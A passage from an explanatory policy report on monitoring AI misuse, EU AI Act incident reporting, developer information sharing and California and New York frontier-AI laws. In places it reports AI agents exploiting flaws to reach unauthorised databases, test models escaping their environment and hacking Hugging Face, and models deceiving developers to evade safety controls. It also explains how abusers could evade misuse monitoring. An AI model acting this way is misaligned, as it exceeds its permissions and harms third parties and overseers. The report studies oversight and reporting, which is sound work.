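Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim. The medical-records company would want to know about a stolen key, or that its own AI agent had exploited a software flaw to get into a database nobody had told it to open. Pogorelec lists this kind of agent behavior among the things Anthropic's monitoring can catch.

If the customer is the attacker, they learn from the alert that the developer has noticed the misuse. A criminal business could also learn to evade detection by varying its requests until the alerts stopped. Smaller organisations face a similar problem when the administrator who receives the alerts is the person misusing the model.

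OpenAI answers that it also receives a signal, which it can use to decide whether to enforce its rules. If the signal isn't enough, it can move the customer to Safety Retention and have people read the flagged text. By then it may have lost the earlier requests, unless the customer has kept them and is willing to share them. OpenAI also gives written notice before the move, so a customer who is misusing the model can leave first.

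Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for eligible organisations, and the banks and large software companies that helped design it are unlikely to be fronts for criminals. Anthropic also keeps its per-request classifiers running. These measures make abusive customers less likely, but they don't help much when a dishonest employee misuses a respectable customer's access.

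Customers may also ignore alerts. A hospital with a small security team could leave them unread for weeks. When AWS detects a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't respond. In their announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline for dealing with an alert.

Customers who control the storage can also simply delete the text or withdraw the key, leaving the monitoring software with nothing to analyse. A developer could respond by refusing further requests, much as Anthropic already rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements. That would stop future misuse but wouldn't recover the evidence of past misuse.

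### Attacks spread over several customers

A thief with API keys from four companies could send one suspicious request through each. In the earlier calculation, the four requests together raised the probability of an attacker to about 50%. If the system analyses each company's data separately, its estimate for each account stays at 0.1%.

Both companies say they built their systems partly to detect misuse coordinated across accounts. But those accounts could all belong to one large customer, and neither company specifies whether its software compares text from different customers. Such comparisons would worry many customers, who asked for separate storage to keep their data apart from everyone else's. Monitoring is divided further when models are sold through cloud platforms, since AWS monitors Bedrock traffic and Google monitors traffic on its own platform.

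The signals themselves might help a little. If OpenAI received "cyber attack" alerts from four customers in the same hour, it could suspect a connection. But a large developer would probably receive many such alerts every day, and their categories and severities don't show which ones are connected.

Metadata is more promising. Developers know when an account sends requests and from which internet address, even if they keep none of the text. If four companies' keys were suddenly used from one address, that would be suspicious whatever the requests were about. But a careful thief would use a different address for each key. The hacking campaign that ran for a month on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers shows that some attackers will go to this kind of trouble.

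Private Retention has a different gap, because OpenAI may keep only flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. If it kept one in ten unflagged requests at random, the chance of it keeping all four requests in a given set would be one in 10,000. OpenAI could avoid this by sampling whole accounts instead of single requests, but its documentation doesn't describe how it chooses the sample.

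### Appealing without showing the evidence

Security testers are the obvious source of false alarms. If the medical-records company hired one to try to break into its software, the tester might make the same three requests as the thief. The company would recognise the tester's work at once, but OpenAI would see only "cyber attack, high".

OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing relevant content. The company can easily do this for the tester's requests, which contain no patient data. An appeal is harder if the alert was about a doctor's questions on lethal drug doses, because the doctor's reasons are in a patient's notes, which the clinics have forbidden the company to share with OpenAI. Appeals are therefore hardest for customers with the most sensitive data, the people these systems are meant to serve.

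A company in this position could remove the patient's details and share the rest. It could also describe the case without quoting it, but OpenAI would then have to trust the description. An independent reviewer with medical clearance could read the notes and report only whether the alert was justified, but neither company offers this in its announcement.

Gogia said of OpenAI's system that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. A bank with a large security department can investigate misuse itself. A five-person company that sells software to clinics might find it easier to accept Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic allows this because fully automated review is optional.

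The developer also loses its best way to measure how often its alerts are wrong, which is to read a random sample of flagged conversations. It has to rely on customers' reports instead, and these may not be representative. Suppose it sends 200 alerts, half of them correct. All 100 customers with false alarms complain, but only 20 of the others confirm that the alert was right. Judging from these 120 reports, the developer would conclude that 83% of its alerts are wrong, when the true figure is 50%. If customers ignored false alarms without reporting them, the developer would underestimate the figure instead.

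### What a category leaves out

Monitoring across requests helps developers detect known dangers that span several requests, but it gives them no new way to notice unknown ones, because the system can flag only what someone has set it to look for. The fraud ring's polite letters about new bank details would match none of the examples Anthropic gives. Neither would a patient summary that omits a drug allergy, which is a fault in the model rather than misuse.

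Developers learn little even from a correct alert. In the case of the chikungunya grant application, Anthropic would have learned from a signal such as "biological, severe" only that it had blocked something serious, which it already knew. The signal would have left out the military research institute that prompted the investigation.

Developers normally study cases of misuse and use them to train better classifiers. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the data in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train models or classifiers. Customers have good reasons to want that promise, but it means that an attack on one customer doesn't help protect others unless someone describes the attack to Anthropic.

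A developer could also search the same storage in a more open-ended way, by running a system like Urania on the stored text and releasing only noisy counts of topics across many customers. This might reveal a common new use without showing anyone's conversations, but the noisy threshold would still hide a ring of ten accounts. Neither company proposes such a search in its announcement, and customers who agreed to security monitoring might reasonably refuse it.

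For now, the customer's own security staff are best placed to understand a new attack. They can read the thief's three requests, work out how they fitted together, and check whether anyone copied the database. The developer would need all of this information to protect its other customers, but the alert it receives contains only the category and severity.

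## What deployers must tell model developers

A customer who understands an attack or a harmful error rarely has a legal duty to explain it to the model's developer. The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating one, because it will require some organisations to report serious harm. But those reports will go to the business that built the product and to regulators, and nobody has to pass them on to the model's developer.

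The Act uses "deployer" for a different party. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which prints the Act's definitions beside the text. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. In the medical-records example, the clinic is the deployer, and the records company is the provider of the product it built on someone else's model. The model's developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission says is not an AI system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

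### From the clinic to the regulator

The reporting duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of that part of the Act, lists the clinic's duties. The clinic must monitor the system as its instructions describe and give the company relevant information about the system's performance. If the clinic has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the company and the regulator. After a serious incident, the clinic must immediately tell the company, then any importer or distributor and the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide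 otherwise. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, and banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules.

Article 72 requires the company to run post-market monitoring. According to the law firm CMS, this means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and checking that the system still complies with the Act. Device makers already do similar monitoring under other laws, and a paragraph reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* lets them add the AI checks to their existing monitoring.

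The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the company to report a serious incident to the national regulator as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It must report no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident, or ten days if someone died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete.

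The deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The second phrase probably refers to cases where the clinic can't reach the company and has to report the incident itself. On another reading, the company's 15 days could start before anyone had told it about the incident.

### What counts as serious

A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

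The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "indirectly" broadly. One of its examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. A breach of rights counts only if it is significant and large-scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

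The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, but it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. The medical-records company would have a weak defence if it argued that its instructions told doctors to check the original notes, because people buy a summariser so that they don't have to read everything.

A summary that omits an allergy is not a serious incident if the doctor notices in time. The Commission wants a high threshold so that regulators don't receive reports that require no action. But if doctors catch 99 omissions in every 100, serious-incident reports include only 1% of them. The clinic's general duty to inform the company could cover the other 99%, though the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

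### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

Very little of this is enforceable yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and postponed its main high-risk rules, including Article 26. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

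The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom a regulator could hold to the reporting duty before December 2027.

Even then, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.) The medical-records company could therefore keep selling an unchanged summariser to private clinics after August 2028 without having to report to anyone under the Act. It would probably have to switch to a newer model eventually, because developers retire old ones, but the amendment doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

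The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to publish it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't release the draft until that September, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that there was still no final version. Separate guidance on post-market monitoring is due by 2 September 2027.

### Where the reports stop

If all these duties already applied, the clinic would tell the company, the company would tell the national regulator, and the regulator would have to notify the Commission immediately, but nobody would have to tell the developer.

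Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. The article doesn't require those companies to give developers any information in return.

Incident reports do reach the model developer when it also sells the finished product. If a developer offered a recruitment tool built on its own model, employers using the tool would have to report serious incidents directly to the developer. Under the 2026 amendment, the developer would then report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This arrangement has several exceptions, including medical devices.

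Otherwise, the developer is most likely to hear about an incident when the company asks for help with the investigation that Article 73 requires. But the company might fix the problem by adding "always list allergies" to its instructions to the model. It would then have no reason to contact the developer, and other companies' products would keep the same fault.

### What contracts add

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the company and whoever supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule, although Article 25 is postponed along with Article 26. The agreement exists to help the company, so it does not have to cover reports to the developer.

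Article 25 also covers organisations that change what a system is for. If a clinic set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would have to tell the clinic about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The original provider can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, and would then have even less contact with the clinic.

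Developers' standard terms have focused on security and misuse. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to promptly report unauthorised access to their accounts, but not wrong answers that hurt someone. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review health advice before it reaches a consumer. This review could prevent some harm, but the policy doesn't require anyone to report the advice that the professional corrects. AWS asks Bedrock customers about suspected violations of its rules, not about faults in a model.

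Customers who buy a model through a cloud provider may not have a contract with its developer. In that case, the written agreement under Article 25 would probably be with the cloud provider, which would need a separate agreement to pass reports on to the developer.

Neither side has much reason to ask for a reporting clause. The company might worry that its report would be used against it in court. The developer might prefer not to know, because a report could start the deadline for its own duty to inform the AI Office. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and could include a short clause requiring the company to send the developer the model's version, the type of error and its consequences, without any patient data.

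### The code of practice for developers

Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet this duty. Its safety and security chapter commits them to post-market monitoring and suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, and privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis. Developers could follow the code without using any particular one of these. The code does not define how private the logging must be, so a system like Clio would presumably qualify, but one that protects privacy much less might too.

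Developers who sign the code must also look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and research papers. They must make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report incidents, and tell them which channels to use. This is the closest EU rules come to ensuring that incident reports reach the model developer, but the code binds only the developer, so the medical-records company can ignore these channels.

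The code's deadlines for a first report largely match those of Article 73.

| Incident | Company to national regulator, Article 73 | Developer to AI Office, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |

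The developer's deadline starts when it learns of its model's involvement, so a developer that hears nothing has nothing to report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list, although many Western businesses now build on Chinese models.

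The code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties behind it whether or not they sign. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule that developers who don't follow an approved code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing doesn't prove compliance, since the 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, a developer can therefore be fined for failing to report an incident it knows about, while the company that first learned of the incident usually has no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

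### A missing allergy, day by day

Suppose a doctor reads a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has a severe reaction and spends two nights in hospital. Four days after the prescription, the doctor compares the summary with the full file and finds the omission.

What happens next depends on whether the software is a medical device. EU device law generally covers software meant to inform treatment decisions, but not software that only stores or retrieves records, so a summariser may or may not count as one. If it is not a device, it is probably not high-risk, because summarising notes is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. In that case, the clinic might complain to the company, but the Act would not require either of them to report the injury.

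If the software is a device that needs outside approval, it will be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. But Article 73 exempts device makers from reporting harm to health under the Act, because they already report it under device law. The table assumes both laws apply in full.

| Who learns of the error | When | Patient data they may receive |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Day 4 | The whole file, which it already holds |
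| The company | Day 4, if the clinic reports immediately | The notes and summary, which it already processes for the clinic |
| The device regulator | By day 14 or 19, depending on whether the company had foreseen this kind of harm | Only what the report requires |
| The developer | No deadline | None, unless the clinic's contract and data protection law allow it |

The developer has no copy of the exchange because of its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, and the clinics' ban on outside storage stops the company from sending one. The ban might still apply even if the company removed the patient's name.

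The company could instead write a file about an invented patient, with the allergy in a similar place among similar notes, and check whether the model omits it again. If the model makes the mistake in 2% of attempts, the company would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. It could then send the developer the invented file and the error rate. These would be more useful for fixing the model than one real conversation, and would reveal nothing about the real patient.

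The company would have to tell the developer about the incident quickly. Until the company has told the regulator, Article 73 forbids it to alter its system during an investigation in a way that might obscure the cause. The draft guidance counts software updates as possible alterations. But the model runs on the developer's servers, and a developer that doesn't know about the incident might update or retire the model in the meantime.

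### How much medicine's reporting systems miss

Medicine has had duties like these for decades. The AI Act's reporting deadlines of 15, ten and two days match those in the EU's medical device rules. In the US, hospitals have ten working days to report deaths linked to a device to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

Congress introduced hospitals' duty to report in 1990, after the US General Accounting Office found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. But after inspecting 17 hospitals, the FDA concluded in 2016 that some hospitals still reported little or nothing to it or to manufacturers.

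The evidence on drugs is similar. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported with the number that had probably occurred. The median study found that 94% went unreported. In the hospital studies that looked separately at serious reactions, the median was 95%, so severity alone did not make doctors report.

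AI errors may be even harder to notice. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug after reading an incomplete summary may blame themselves, and may not know which model wrote the summary. But investigators can try to reproduce the error by rerunning the model on the same notes, which would be unsafe to do with a patient's allergic reaction.

Low reporting rates make it more important that reports reach the developer. Suppose one fault in a model seriously harms 100 patients a year, spread evenly over the products of 50 companies, and people report 6% of cases. That would produce about six reports, with a 73% chance that each went to a different company. In that case, each company would see a single mistake, which it could dismiss as bad luck. The developer would see all six, but only if the companies passed them on.

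### The burden on small clinics

US medical device law exempts doctors' offices from the reporting duty it places on hospitals. This spares small practices some paperwork but loses evidence from places where doctors write many prescriptions. The AI Act has no such exemption for small clinics. Its 2026 amendment eases requirements for smaller businesses, but mainly for those that build AI systems, which may keep simpler documentation and quality controls.

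A two-doctor clinic can't be expected to know which model its software uses or which regulator supervises it. The software company could make reporting much easier by adding a button beside each summary that marks it as wrong and saves the notes, the output and the model's version in the company's own records. The clinic would still have to report a serious incident, but the company could help.

This would move much of the work to the company, which may also be small. If it served 300 such clinics and each doctor marked one summary a week, it would receive 600 reports a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take 50 hours, more than a full-time job. The company could group the reports by type of error with software, read a few from each group, and send the developer only the totals and some invented test files.

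The button would record only the omissions that doctors noticed, and the unnoticed ones are more dangerous. To find those, the company could pay a few willing clinics to compare a random sample of summaries with the full files. If the model left out an allergy in 2% of cases, checking 500 summaries of patients with allergies would turn up about ten omissions. The doctors checking the summaries would already be allowed to read the notes, and the developer would need only the error rate.

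## Sharing incidents between companies and with governments

After a developer closes the fraud ring's ten accounts, the ring can open ten more with another developer that doesn't know about the letters to tenants. The first developer could warn the others in confidence, and it would also report the scheme to an authority if the law required it. Someone could also describe the scheme in a public database, where every developer could read about it, but so could anyone who wanted to copy it.

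Information sharing and incident reporting have different purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), companies share information continuously and in both directions, mainly to prevent future harm. An incident report goes one way, usually to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers, and its members would have less to report if those definitions were narrow.

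### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. It covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons). According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining the scope. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their systems for detecting misuse.

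The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, but neither document gives the number of warnings or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. There is no published deadline for sharing. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with other leading developers next.

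The fraud ring would fall outside the agreement because its letters don't bypass any safeguard, it isn't attacking a model, and rent fraud is not a large-scale danger to society. But developers sometimes warn each other about more ordinary deception, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya.

Protections for the people whose conversations led to a warning are less clear. The Forum's brief describes compliance with antitrust law and protections for members' intellectual property, and lists "threat actor profiling" among the permitted uses. Neither the brief nor the progress update sets out rules for users' personal data.

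### The proposed American sharing centre

Deployers aren't part of this agreement, although some will be the first to notice an attack. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn each other about cyber attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards.

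In February 2026, a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing centre, had already argued against building a new one. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, took the same view before a House subcommittee in June, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

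This seems right for stolen access keys. If a thief used the medical-records company's key to plan an attack on a hospital, the health industry's existing centre could warn other companies that sell to hospitals. But these centres deal mainly with security threats, so a report that a model leaves out drug allergies would not obviously belong with any of them.

### California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours

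California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The National Law Review summarises what counts as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that results in death or injury
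- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that such a risk has materially increased.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report requires no user data. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

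The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, though even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The section on incident reports doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it, nor does it require the state to warn other developers. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, so there is no official count yet.

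The definition soon proved narrow. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state confirmed that the hack fell below the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

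OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It would have covered the July hack, but not people using a model to write fraudulent letters. In September, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November.

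New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that incident reports under the act have the same four fields as those under California's law, and that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

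California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes New York's as running from when the developer determines that one occurred. Under New York's rule, a company that took ten days to decide whether an incident had occurred could still report on day 13. The Forum argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, but California addresses this by letting developers amend a report later.

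New York also acknowledges that developers can see little of downstream use. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated company has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the passage. This provision doesn't require anyone to supply the missing information.

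Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### What anyone can look up

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025 to help governments collect comparable reports. Its template has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering such things as the harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system. The framework is voluntary, sets no deadline, and lets whoever adopts it decide who can read the reports. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm to property, so the fraud ring would probably qualify.

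The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, already accepts reports from anyone. Its editors review submissions, most of which are based on news stories, and group articles about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But the count depends heavily on what journalists notice. It may never include a fault that causes a hundred injuries in a hundred clinics without drawing press coverage, even though it would almost certainly include a chatbot insulting a celebrity.

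| Channel | Who receives the report | Deadline | Protection for the sender | Protection for the people concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | The six members | None published | Confidentiality and limits on use | No published rules on personal data |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority in an emergency | Exempt from records requests | Required fields need no user data |
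| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets | Required fields need no user data |
| OECD framework | Whoever adopts it | None | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it |
| AI Incident Database | Everyone | None | None, since the entries are public | Editors' judgement, though linked articles may name people |

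### A report on the fraud ring

Suppose a tenant's bank traces some missing rent to the ring and tells the developer, which finds the ten accounts and closes them. It could then send other developers this report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Asks for polite letters telling tenants that their landlord's bank details have changed, and repeats the request for many unrelated buildings |
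| Affected capability | Ordinary letter writing; no safeguard bypassed |
| Technical indicators | About 40 letters per account each week, when most property managers write one; requests arrive at regular intervals, probably from a script |
| Scale | Ten accounts and 400 conversations a week |
| Severity | Three tenants lost £3,600 in total; no physical harm |
| Confidence | High; the tenants' bank confirmed the fraud |
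| Response | Accounts closed; new check on repeated letters about bank details |

This report identifies no user or tenant, but another developer could act on it the same day. Suppose that developer's service has 5,000 property managers who typically request one such letter a week, and a similar ring of ten busy accounts. The developer could search for accounts that requested more than ten letters about different buildings. The search might find the ring's ten accounts and five large letting agencies, so staff would review 15 accounts instead of 5,010.

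The severity field would help the developer decide how urgently to do this, and the description of the technique would supply the category its classifiers lacked. The developer can train a new classifier without the original letters, because it can write realistic ones about invented tenants.

But the ring could defeat the search by opening 400 accounts and requesting one letter from each, so that each account looked like an ordinary property manager's. If the letters all directed rent to the same bank account, its number would connect them, but the number is personal data, and the ring might have hijacked the bank account from someone else. The number is more useful to the bank, which can freeze the account, than to another AI developer. The tenants' names are useful to whoever warns the victims, and the identities behind the ten accounts are useful to the police.

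Technical indicators can be personal data too. An internet address, for example, can lead to one household, although a regular interval between requests identifies nobody. A useful rule would be for reports to describe behaviour and leave out anything that points to a particular person or account.

### How a shared list becomes tracking

Developers could stop the ring faster by sharing the email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards behind its accounts. Another developer could then close matching accounts before the ring used them to request letters. One precedent is Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals, including email addresses and usernames, about accounts that break their child-safety rules. Each company is supposed to investigate for itself before acting on a signal.

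Child abuse is a stronger reason for such sharing than rent fraud. A developer now knows only what a person does on its own service. If developers exchanged identifiers for every kind of suspected misuse, each would learn from a match that the person also uses a competitor's model and that the competitor suspects them of something. The second developer might then examine the person's conversations and send back what it found. This would be surveillance by the working definition, and it would extend across companies.

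Replacing each identifier with a hash would offer little protection. There are only about a billion possible UK mobile numbers, for example, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in seconds to see which ones match. More careful cryptography can hide the entries that don't match, but it still reveals the ones that do, because finding them is the purpose of the exchange.

Sharing would also multiply mistakes. Suppose someone uses three developers' services, and each service wrongly closes one account in 1,000 every year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing all three accounts in a year is one in a billion. If all three developers automatically acted on a shared list, the chance would be about one in 330. The person would also have to appeal to three companies, two of which had seen no evidence.

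### Why companies keep quiet

A developer that shares a warning puts something damaging about itself in writing. A customer's lawyer could later use the warning to show that the developer knew about a fault, and competitors could use it in sales pitches.

OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face hack is unlikely to have encouraged other developers to share incidents. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating OpenAI and other developers, and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy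 policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The lawsuit and investigations don't show that OpenAI should have kept quiet. Hugging Face was the victim and might have gone public itself, and the lawsuit is about OpenAI's security and public statements, not its decision to disclose. Despite the investigations, OpenAI reported six more incidents in September and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had affected them. Pressure from regulators may have made OpenAI more open about incidents that outsiders could discover anyway, but it probably discourages disclosure of near misses that nobody else would hear about.

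Employees may also be reluctant to share information. Duball cites a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for allegedly giving confidential information to independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, staff at other developers will probably check with a lawyer before answering evaluators' questions.

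The US has tried to solve this problem for cyber attacks. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) lists the protections in a 2015 law for companies that share technical details of threats with the government. These details are exempt from public-records requests, and regulators may not use them for enforcement. The law also exempts such sharing between companies from antitrust rules. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The law expired in autumn 2025, and Congress then temporarily extended it.

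These protections would probably cover a jailbreak that defeats a security control, but not the fraud ring's polite letters. Some other legal protections have weakened. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new council for the government and operators of critical infrastructure lacks the liability protections its predecessor had.

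The Forum also points out that companies would share fewer warnings with competitors if doing so could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Lawmakers could protect the warning itself and leave regulators free to investigate the same facts through other evidence. They shouldn't exempt everything a company has shared, because a company could then protect an embarrassing incident by mentioning it to a competitor first.

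### What competitors may lawfully discuss

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

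The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it is a poor guide to the risk of sharing incidents. A warning about fraudulent letters doesn't affect prices or delay a product. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers would take a greater risk by agreeing to ban the same customers, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone may be organising an illegal boycott. Sharing a description of the scheme and letting each developer decide whom to ban is therefore safer for the companies as well as for users' privacy.

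In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Meserole had also asked for clearer guidance. Guidance seems enough for incident sharing, since developers mainly need to know that a routine warning is lawful. A broad exemption could also protect agreements to delay products or exclude smaller rivals.

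### What pilots get in return

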